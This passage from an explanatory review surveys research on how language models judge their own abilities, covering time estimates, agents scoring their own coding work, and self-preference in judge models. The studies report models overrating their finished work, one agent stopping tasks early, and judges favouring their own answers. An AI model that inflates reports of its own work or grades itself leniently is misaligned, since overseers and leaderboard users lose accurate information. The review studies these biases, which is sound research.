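Models also overestimate human reasoning outside this game. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions. Models including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo expected people to choose more rationally than they did, a mistake that people also make about one another. Models seem to expect humans to reason less carefully than AI does, but often still more carefully than humans actually do.

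### Trust in experts and algorithms

People often distrust algorithms, even ones that outperform human experts. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested whether models share this attitude. It asked eight models from 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and "an algorithm" with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight rated the expert higher on average, by 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 31 points (Llama 3 70B). The gap widened when the prompt used "LLM agent" instead of "algorithm".

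The models made different choices when they could see track records. In a second experiment, each model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes. It then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. In each trial, one had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human had the better record in half of the trials, so a model that read the records correctly would have bet on the human half of the time.

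Most models favoured the algorithm. They bet on the algorithm 70% of the time when predicting students' performance. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials, the cardiologist in 35%, and neither clearly in the rest. When the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the bias probably came from the labels.

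Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models no longer stated a preference for human experts. Average trust in humans and algorithms was about equal for five of the models and slightly favoured algorithms for GPT-5, and all six gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would predict. The newer models also bet much more accurately. The table shows how likely a model was to bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

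| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

When the human was the better predictor, the smaller models from 2024 did worse than chance. The newer models usually followed the evidence, and their remaining preference for algorithms was not quite statistically significant. The study's main finding, that what models said conflicted with how they bet, therefore applies mostly to older models.

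These experiments provide little evidence of how a model ranks itself, because the model was choosing between two other parties. A program that predicts heart disease may have nothing in common with a language model, and a model could trust doctors more than such programs while trusting itself more than either. The change in stated trust is still informative. Bo and colleagues suggest it may come from better reasoning and from training data in which people write more favourably about AI. If so, a model's general opinion of humans and machines could change without any change in the people it is judging.

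### What students find hard

A model that tutors students or sets exams has to predict what people can't do. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models saw each question with its correct answer. The researchers compared the ratings with difficulty levels based on real students' results.

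A rank correlation of 1 means that a model puts the questions in the same order as the students' results do, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.28, with a range from 0.41 for SAT mathematics to 0.13 for medicine. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Stronger models' rankings matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results.

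The difficulty ratings were also bunched together and too low, so the models expected students to find the questions easier than the students did. This matters more for placement than the order of the questions, because a model could order every question correctly and still overestimate how many a student would get right.

The models' mistakes were a poor guide to which questions students found hard. Over 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students. A difficulty ranking based on the models' answers correlated with students' difficulty at only 0.13 in medicine and 0.39 in SAT mathematics. Li and colleagues describe these correlations as even worse than those of the models' explicit difficulty ratings, but they are about the same as those of the average model's ratings and worse only than those of the better models.

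Telling the models to answer as a weak student usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical questions fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, while GPT-4o's rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that knows an answer cannot act as if it didn't. The prompts barely described a weak student and included no examples of real students' mistakes, so more detailed prompts might work better.

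Role-play did help when the researchers averaged a model's difficulty ratings across several roles, which raised the correlation with students' results from 0.28 to 0.35 overall and from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5. They attribute the improvement to averaging out noise, not to successful imitation of students.

Li and colleagues also report that difficulty ratings barely predicted the models' own errors, with an average AUROC of 0.56. They interpret this as a lack of self-knowledge, but the prompt asked about students and included the correct answer. A model's rating could be accurate for students and still not predict the model's own errors.

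### A persona is not a person

Those results also show a problem with Xu and colleagues' persona test of overplacement. In that test, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimated how many of ten science questions they would get right, both as themselves and in different roles.

By Moore and Healy's definition, all three models underplaced themselves against the expert persona and overplaced themselves against the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also overplaced themselves against the randomly chosen person, while Claude was close to neutral. When the researchers gave the models personas of different races, genders and ages, Llama and Claude became underconfident in every role.

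However, the test compared these estimates with the model's own accuracy in each role, not with real people's accuracy. Suppose a model expects to get 40% of some four-option questions right, and does. It also predicts 25% for a layman, which is about what a real layman would score by guessing. If the model still gets 40% right while playing the layman, the test counts the layman prediction as 15 points too low and the model as having overplaced itself by 15 points.

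The models predicted that experts would do better than them and that laymen would do worse. That order is often correct, but the test cannot show whether the predicted gaps were the right size.

### How long the work will take

Models can misjudge their own speed, which should be easier to compare because anyone can time a model. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would take to complete each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a haiku, debugging a program or summarising a document, and then timed them. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 4.4 times the actual duration (median 3.6), and GPT-5's averaged 7.0 times (median 6.1). These models often predicted minutes for work that took seconds.

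The other two models, both small and open, tended to underestimate. Their median estimates were 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates had little or no relationship to how long each task took. The finding that models overestimate by 4 to 7 times therefore comes only from two OpenAI models.

GPT-5 had some idea of which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of 0.55 between its estimates and the actual times. Garikaparthi then chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder was supposed to finish sooner. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two, which suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty. The test is small, and some of the time differences were tiny. In one pair, the tasks took 8.3 and 8.4 seconds.

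*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, published in August 2026, reports similar errors in newer models on longer work. The researchers tested Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, which are both coding tools. Their test suite, AgentTime, had 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Fable's predictions were about three times the actual duration, and Sol's were about seven times. The errors were largest on short tasks, and some predictions for tasks lasting several hours were accurate.

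They also asked how long each task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Both models predicted slightly shorter times for themselves than for a frontier AI agent. They predicted that a human expert would take three to four times as long as they would, although this depended on the task:

- On short tasks, neither model expected to be faster than a human.
- On the longest tasks, they expected to be about ten times as fast.
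- On OSWorld, a benchmark that involves operating a desktop computer, both expected human experts to do better.

For one very large job, rewriting a program called LuaJIT, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person.

The researchers reported no human times for these tasks, so their results can't confirm the claimed advantage directly. It can be compared with the models' errors about themselves. If a model's estimate for humans is correct, its real advantage is

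claimed advantage × (predicted own time ÷ actual own time)

With a claimed advantage of four, the corrected advantage would be 4 × 3 = 12 for Fable and 4 × 7 = 28 for Sol. Both models would then be far faster relative to people than they believe. Their comparison would be right only if they overestimated human times by as much as their own. This calculation is rough because the claimed advantage varies by task and the figures come from different sets of sessions. It also leaves out quality, and an agent can finish quickly by stopping too early. On the ProgramBench benchmark, Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the task's complexity.

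### Why models may give human-scale estimates

Training on human writing could explain much of this. A model can learn from project plans, tutorials and forum posts how long people take to write a program or a report. These texts contain little about how long a particular model takes, which also depends on things the model can't see, such as the hardware it runs on. In Garikaparthi's example, a short piece of code takes 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one. A model that starts from the human figure and reduces it too little will overestimate how long it will take, while still predicting that it will be faster than people.

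The AgentTime results fit this account, since both models gave themselves less time than a human but far more than they needed. The same researchers also tested two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which tended to guess about an hour and a half for any ProgramBench task. That looks more like a typical figure for that kind of work than an estimate of their own speed. The account doesn't explain why the small open models underestimated their times. The overestimates could also have other sources, such as records of slower AI agents in the training data.

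Access to a clock solves part of the problem. Agents with a tool that reported elapsed time could nearly always say how long they had worked. When the researchers removed timestamps from a transcript of the work, the errors doubled. But *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) found that, even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on the paper's adjusted scale for how well decisions about using tools matched human perceptions of time.

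### How the same agents graded their work

AgentTime also asked agents to score their finished work on ProgramBench, a benchmark that involves recreating a program without seeing its source code. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 overrated themselves by about 20% on average, and their self-assigned scores had little relation to their actual performance. Among the newer models, Sol overrated itself by 7 points, while Claude Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15 points.

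Ranking the newer models by the scores they gave themselves would have reversed their order. Opus 5 passed about 97% of the tests and Sol 82%, but adding the average errors to these results gives self-scores of roughly 82 to 86 for Opus 5 and 89 for Sol.

It is unclear whether the newer models are really more modest. The older ones scored themselves in response to the task prompt, which asked them to judge from their "own sense of effort". The newer ones answered a separate question, "How well did you do?", which may have prompted more doubt. Opus 5 also had almost no room to overrate itself. Neither newer model recognised how badly it had done on one large program, where both guessed about 70% but actually scored 7% and 14.5%.

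### Where models rank themselves too high or too low

On exam questions that models find easy, they probably underestimate how well they do compared with students. A model that scores 95% can overestimate its own score by at most 5 points. If it overestimates students' scores by more than that, it must underestimate how it compares with them. Li and colleagues' results suggest this pattern, but the researchers neither asked the models to predict their own scores nor converted the difficulty ratings into predicted scores for students.

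Models probably also underestimate their speed relative to people, most clearly on short tasks, where they claim no advantage and overestimate their own time the most. They may be more accurate on tasks that take them several hours. They believe people are better at operating a desktop computer, but the AgentTime figures can't show whether that is correct or outdated.

Models rank AI above humans in strategic reasoning, but the guessing game doesn't show that they overestimate the gap or rank themselves highest. The trust experiments don't show a consistent ranking either, since older models preferred human experts but newer ones didn't.

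Overplacement is most likely on long, difficult tasks that models often fail. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, predicted it would solve 99% of a set of hard software tasks but solved 22%. It overplaced itself against human developers unless it overestimated them by 77 points as well. People tend to underplace themselves on hard tasks, and models might do the same. To find out, researchers would have to ask models to predict their own results and those of a specific group of people, then have the models and the people do the tasks.

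## How self-preference in model graders is measured

Tests in which agents grade only their own work, such as AgentTime, can reveal overestimation but not overplacement. When a judge model scores its own answers alongside others, it also ranks itself, and researchers can check that ranking. Developers use judge models to build leaderboards and produce training data, so how a judge scores its own work can affect which model ranks first and what later models learn.

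Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. To tell these cases apart, researchers need an estimate of quality that does not come from the judge, and their methods differ mainly in where they get that estimate.

### Counting how often a judge picks itself

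The simplest measure is the self-win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its own answer to another model's. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, calculated it for 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All the judges compared their own unsigned answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge's two choices contradicted each other.

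The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), exam questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Judges that were better at the tasks picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.77 respectively. Fair judges would produce the same pattern, because a better model's own answers are good more often.

Suppose one judge's answers are better in 70 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in exactly those 70. A second judge's answers are better in 30 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in 45. The first judge has the higher self-win rate, but only the second picked its own answers when they were not better.

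### Comparing judges with one another

When several models grade one another, the other judges' scores can serve as the missing estimate of quality. The scores in such a table depend on how generous each judge is, how good each model is and whether a judge favours a particular model. To isolate favouritism, researchers calculate a residual for each score:

residual = score − judge's mean − model's mean + overall mean

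Here is the smallest possible case, with two models that judge themselves and each other:

| | Score for A | Score for B | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Model's mean | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

Judge A's residual for itself is 8 − 7 − 7.5 + 7 = 0.5. Judge B's is 7 − 7 − 6.5 + 7, which is also 0.5. The two self-residuals are always equal when there are only two judges. If the two models' answers are equally good, B is fair and A has favoured itself. But if A's answers are two points better, A is fair, and B has favoured itself by scoring both models' answers the same. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can show which judge is biased.

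Using more judges helps because one that disagrees with ten others stands out. But the residual still measures disagreement with the group, so it cannot detect a bias that all the judges share.

*COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, September 2026) used this method on 11 open models that answer questions about images. Every model graded all 11 models' conversations by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. Each score in the resulting 11-by-11 table is based on 14,400 verdicts. All 11 models favoured themselves, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured itself most, by 12.9 points, while the other ten averaged about 1.6. Ministral-3-8B, the second weakest, favoured itself least, by 0.5 points.

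A fair judge would also have a slightly positive self-residual in this table, because the other judges' favouritism raises the overall mean, which the formula adds back, without raising the fair judge's own two means. If favouritism were the only distortion, an average residual of 2.6 would mean the true average bias was about 2.9 points, and a fair judge would have a residual of 2.9 / 11, or about 0.3. Ministral's result is therefore close to what a fair judge would get.

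The majority verdict of the 11 judges was a fairly good standard in this case. On a sample of 400 conversations, it agreed with human graders 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. The strictest judge marked 40% of answers correct and the most lenient 72%, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst models.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, August 2026) found that a single judge can decide which model ranks first. Nine models carried out 178 requests that users had sent to a research agent for scientists. Three judges scored each result from 0 to 10 without seeing the model's name. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models being scored. The table gives the three judges' average scores for the two leading models.

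| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge to rank itself first. Because it gave Opus a low score, it led by 0.42 points when the researchers averaged all three judges' scores. Without GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, Opus would have led by about 0.1 points.

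Brueckner and colleagues measured self-preference as

(judge's score for itself − judge's average score for the others) − (peers' score for it − peers' average score for the others)

This measure is Moore and Healy's formula for overplacement, with the other judges' scores in place of the true ones. The result was +0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and +0.11 for Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored itself about 0.2 points lower than the other judges scored it, so it did not overestimate itself by this standard. It overplaced itself because it marked the other eight models down by about a point on average.

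No person scored this work, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have found real faults in Opus's work that the other two judges missed. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same company, second of nine, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was recognising a familiar style or had a different but reasonable view of quality.

### Comparing self-scores with human ratings

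Human ratings provide a standard that does not depend on other models. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain what makes different types of merchant, such as grocery stores and dating services, more or less risky for a payment network. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations ten times. Twenty-six experts from the payments industry scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written them.

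| Model | Its score for itself | Other models' average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 |

Claude and GPT-5.1, the two models that the experts rated highest, scored themselves about 0.3 points below the other models' consensus. Gemini and Grok scored themselves more than 0.7 points above it. When the researchers hid the models' names, these gaps shrank by about a quarter on average, but none changed direction.

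Subtracting the peers' average from a judge's self-score does not remove the judge's general strictness, so a strict judge can seem self-critical. Wang and colleagues describe Claude and GPT-5.1 as self-critical on this basis. Claude marked GPT-5.1 down by 0.33 points, about as much as it marked itself down (0.31), so it did not place itself lower relative to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol would also count as self-critical by this measure, although it was the only K-Bench judge to put itself first.

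On average, the models gave scores 0.46 points higher than the experts did. GPT-5.1's score for itself almost exactly matched the experts' score, Claude's was 0.20 points higher, and Gemini's and Grok's were each more than a point higher. Gemini's self-score was the highest of the five, although the experts ranked it third.

On average, the five models scored their own work 0.63 points higher than the experts did, and other models' work about 0.42 points higher. Only about a third of the apparent self-inflation was therefore specific to their own work, and the rest was general leniency.

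These figures come from one set of explanations per model. Scoring that set ten times shows how consistent a judge is, but not how it would grade other explanations it wrote. Expert opinion can also differ from the correct answer, and the experts may have missed something. When the researchers compared the models' risk levels with four years of transaction data, Gemini's matched the data better than GPT-5.1's, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.56. But each model had rated only 15 types of merchant, too few to show that Gemini was really better.

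### Checking against correct answers

When questions have correct answers, researchers can subtract how often a judge's own answer is right from how often the judge picks it. This difference can miss errors, because the times a judge wrongly picks its own answer can offset the times it wrongly rejects it. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own answer is right in 80. If the judge picks its own answer in 72 of those 80 pairs and in 8 of the other 20, it picks itself 80 times. The difference is then zero, even though the judge chose the wrong answer 16 times.

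Chen and colleagues therefore calculated two rates from such pairs. The legitimate share is how often the judge's answer was correct when it picked its own answer, which in the example is 72 / 80, or 90%. The harmful rate is how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right, which is 8 / 20, or 40%.

Most of the wins that large models gave themselves were deserved. In mathematics, the legitimate share was 97% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95% for Llama 3.3 70B, and on the other two benchmarks their shares ranged from 81% to 89%. But a high share mainly reflects ability at the task, so it does not show that these models were good judges. In the example, a judge that always picked itself would still have a legitimate share of 80%.

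The harmful rate is a better test of bias because it counts only cases where the judge should have picked the other answer. Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the 11 models, still preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on exam questions.

### When the judge cannot solve the question

Even a high harmful rate may not be due to self-preference. The rate covers only questions that the judge answered wrongly, and a model that cannot solve a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer. It might then favour a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

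Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The judge then compared the replacement with the same correct answer as before. They defined self-preference as the excess:

chance of picking its own wrong answer − chance of picking another model's wrong answer

If a judge has a 50% chance of picking its own wrong answers and a 45% chance of picking other models' wrong answers to the same questions, its excess is 5 percentage points. For tasks without correct answers, such as summarising news, the researchers instead used answers that outside judge models rated worse.

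They applied this correction to four earlier studies, including Chen's, in a total of 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no excess or a negative one. The average hides large differences between models and tasks, as these examples show:

| Judge | Task | Chance of picking its own wrong or worse answer | Excess, in points |
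|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Seven of the 11 judges showed no excess self-preference in mathematics, but seven of the same 11 still showed a statistically significant excess on exam questions. Between 31% and 40% of Qwen2.5-72B's apparent bias remained on the exam, mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to favour their own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior summaries.

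The replacement answers may have been less convincing than the judge's own, which would leave an excess even without self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once with only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge and once with only models of similar accuracy. The results were consistent with the main analysis but less precise.

The figures for strong models are uncertain because these models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points in mathematics comes from only 20 questions. In the rerun, the uncorrected figure for this model was 54%, compared with 86% in Chen's original study. Chen counted final verdicts after showing each pair in both orders, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the judge assigned to its choices.

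The uncorrected rate is still useful. On a leaderboard, the excess that remains after the correction shows whether a judge treats its own answers differently from its rivals'. But when a model must decide whether to keep its own answer or accept a better one, the uncorrected rate matters more because it shows how often the model keeps a wrong answer, whether from self-preference or poor judgement.

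### Comparing answers of equal quality

Advice and explanations often have no single correct answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore looked for answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two outside judges, a GPT-5 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

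Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted a win only if the model picked the same answer both times. To find out how often the model would consistently pick any particular answer, they also gave it pairs written by two other models and chose one answer in each pair as the target. The measure is

rate of consistently picking its own answer − rate of consistently picking the target answer

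LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answers 74.1% of the time and the targets 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against its own answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had a self-preference close to zero.

A result near zero can mean that a judge is inconsistent rather than fair. Llama 3.2 3B consistently picked its own answers in 0.7% of pairs and the targets in 0.7%, because it almost never made the same choice after the order changed. When one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer only 51% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore set apart the seven models that picked the clearly better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three were in between.

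The method depends on how well the outside judges measured quality. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap within which the researchers treated scores as equal. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces this error but does not remove it. Three human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample.

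Yang and colleagues say subtracting the target rate removes general preferences for style, but it removes them only partly. Suppose a judge likes numbered lists and always writes them, while other models rarely do. It will pick its own answers more often than the targets, even if it would like a numbered list just as much from another model. This would distort a leaderboard in the judge's favour, but it would not mean the judge favours answers because they are its own.

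General strictness could explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's low self-score in the merchant-risk study, but it cannot explain the model's result here, which is therefore better evidence of a bias against its own work. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, strongly favoured the name Claude in Lehr's word tests. A model's preference for its own name is evidently distinct from a preference for its own unsigned writing, so a test of one does not measure the other.

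### Whether stronger models judge themselves more fairly

Stronger models deserve more of the wins they give themselves, but several studies found that they are more biased when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the harmful rate rose with ability in mathematics and on exam questions, and less clearly in programming. This was not just because stronger models fail on harder questions. In the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, which corrects for that, the excess on exam questions rose steadily with the size of the Qwen model:

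| Qwen2.5 model | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, in points | +2.8 | +10.3 | +12.9 | +17.1 | +19.3 |

One possible reason is that larger models are better at recognising their own writing.

A strong judge can give itself fewer undeserved wins in total even if it is more likely to pick its own answer when that answer is wrong. In the mathematics rerun, Qwen2.5-72B had a 54% chance of picking its own wrong answer, but only 20 such questions came up, so it gave itself about 11 undeserved wins. Llama 3.2 3B had only a 31% chance but faced 144 such questions, so it gave itself about 44. Someone choosing a judge for a whole benchmark might therefore prefer the larger model, although its rare mistakes would be harder to correct.

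The pattern is less clear across model families. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote some of the best answers and was almost neutral, while LongCat-Flash-Chat also wrote good answers but favoured itself most. In the table by Teja and colleagues, bias showed no steady trend with ability. The weakest model had by far the largest bias, and the second weakest had the smallest.

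In the merchant-risk study, the two models that the experts rated highest also overrated themselves least. This may not mean that better models are fairer, because the models' scores for themselves covered a narrower range (8.52 to 9.34) than the experts' ratings (7.73 to 8.88). The narrower range alone could make the weaker models overrate themselves most, as with the apparent Dunning-Kruger effect in models.

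The studies disagree partly because they measure different things: a model's bias after a mistake, its bias between equally good answers, or its total undeserved wins. These need not rise or fall together. The studies also compare different sets of models. Roytburg and colleagues tested several sizes of model within the same families, while Yang and colleagues tested models from many developers.

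The same model can favour itself in one test and other models in another. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on exam questions and −3.8 in mathematics, and it favoured other models' answers by 15.1 points in the equal-quality test. Both tests of Llama 3.1 8B used requests from AlpacaEval, yet it favoured itself by 6.8 points when its answer was the worse one and favoured others by 6.0 points when the answers were equally good. The two studies used different rival models and counted wins differently, so it is unclear how much of this reversal comes from the quality of the answers.

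## Why graders favour their own work and what reduces it

Judges in these tests usually see answers without their authors' names, so it is not obvious how they could favour their own. There are four main explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The judge recognises its own text | The bias grows as the judge gets better at picking out its own text, and disappears when it can't |
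| The judge prefers text that it finds predictable | The judge favours equally predictable text by other authors just as much |
| The judge repeats the mistake it made when answering | The bias appears on questions the judge got wrong, and extends to other models' answers with the same mistake |
| The judge responds to a name | The bias disappears when names are absent and reverses when someone swaps them |

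More than one explanation can be true, and each needs a different remedy. For example, hiding names does not help when a judge makes the same mistake in grading that it made in answering.

### Whether judges recognise their own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed the recognition explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries by people. Each model was then given pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and chose in separate conversations which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

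The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate, and as they improved, they favoured their own summaries more. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or vowel counts, fit the same linear trend, with those that recognised their own summaries less also favouring them less. Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before the training, so the models' stronger preference for their own work wasn't simply due to better summaries.

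This is good evidence that self-recognition and self-preference are linked, but weaker evidence that recognition causes the preference. The training taught each model to answer a question about two summaries by giving the number of its own. A model might do the same when asked which summary is better, even if recognition doesn't normally affect its preferences. The unrelated tasks can't rule this out, because none of them trained a model to point to its own summary.

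Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes swapping the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2, but Llama 2 is a poor test because it reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed. Names can therefore sometimes sway a judge, as assigned identities did in the word tests.

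Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, doubt that recognition is the main cause, because the models they tested could hardly recognise their own writing. Ten models each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. Each model then read the texts one at a time and chose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. When asked only whether they had written a text, they were right 82% of the time on short texts and 72% on long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no.

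GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts, but the ten models named them in 94.0% of guesses about short texts and 97.7% of guesses about long ones. Only five of the ten ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did so for a long one. In the reasoning the researchers could read, models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top tier and credited them with good writing, in effect using beliefs about rank to guess authorship. GPT-5 attributed one passage to Claude because of the phrase "not merely", but Gemini had written it and used that phrase more than any other model.

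The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because comparing two answers, one of them its own, is easier for a model than naming the author of a single text. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any real extent, and it rarely identified a text as its own.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a link between recognition and bias in more recent models. Their judges decided whether answers met yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a program would pass a particular test. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed work by the rate for unrelated models' failed work, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. For nine open models judging code, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own work and 0.72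 when it didn't. But the bias could also affect recognition, since a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one may be more willing to claim it.

### Whether judges prefer predictable text

A language model assigns a probability to each successive word of a text (strictly, to each token, which may be part of a word). Perplexity measures how surprising the whole text is to the model:

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>

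A text's perplexity is 4 if the model gave every word a probability of 1/4, and 20 if it gave every word 1/20. Models write by choosing words to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this explains the bias, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4 showed the largest bias of the eight AI judges. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one.

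For six open judges, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, those four chose the more predictable answer about as often whether they or another model had written it.

The test could not cover GPT-4 because the researchers had no access to its probabilities. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own answers overall even though it favoured predictable text. Pombal and colleagues also found bias among similarly predictable texts. In the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio for nine open judges was still 1.48 on code. It was 1.03 on medical conversations, but these judges had already shown little bias there.

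*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that judges give their own answers more attention, meaning that the network puts more weight on those parts of its input. The paper suggests that this may partly explain the bias. But a judge might give more attention to any text it recognises or can easily predict, so these measurements inside the network don't settle what causes the bias.

### Disguising the author

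If models favour their own answers because they recognise them, disguising those answers should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and dropped those where the judge's choice changed with the order.

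Before the answers were disguised, the stronger models overstated how often they beat the others, and the weaker ones understated it. By its own judgments, DeepSeek-V3 won 73% of its comparisons, but it had the right answer in only 66%. This is overplacement, because a win rate compares a model with its rivals. Random mistakes would instead have pulled every model's claimed win rate towards 50%.

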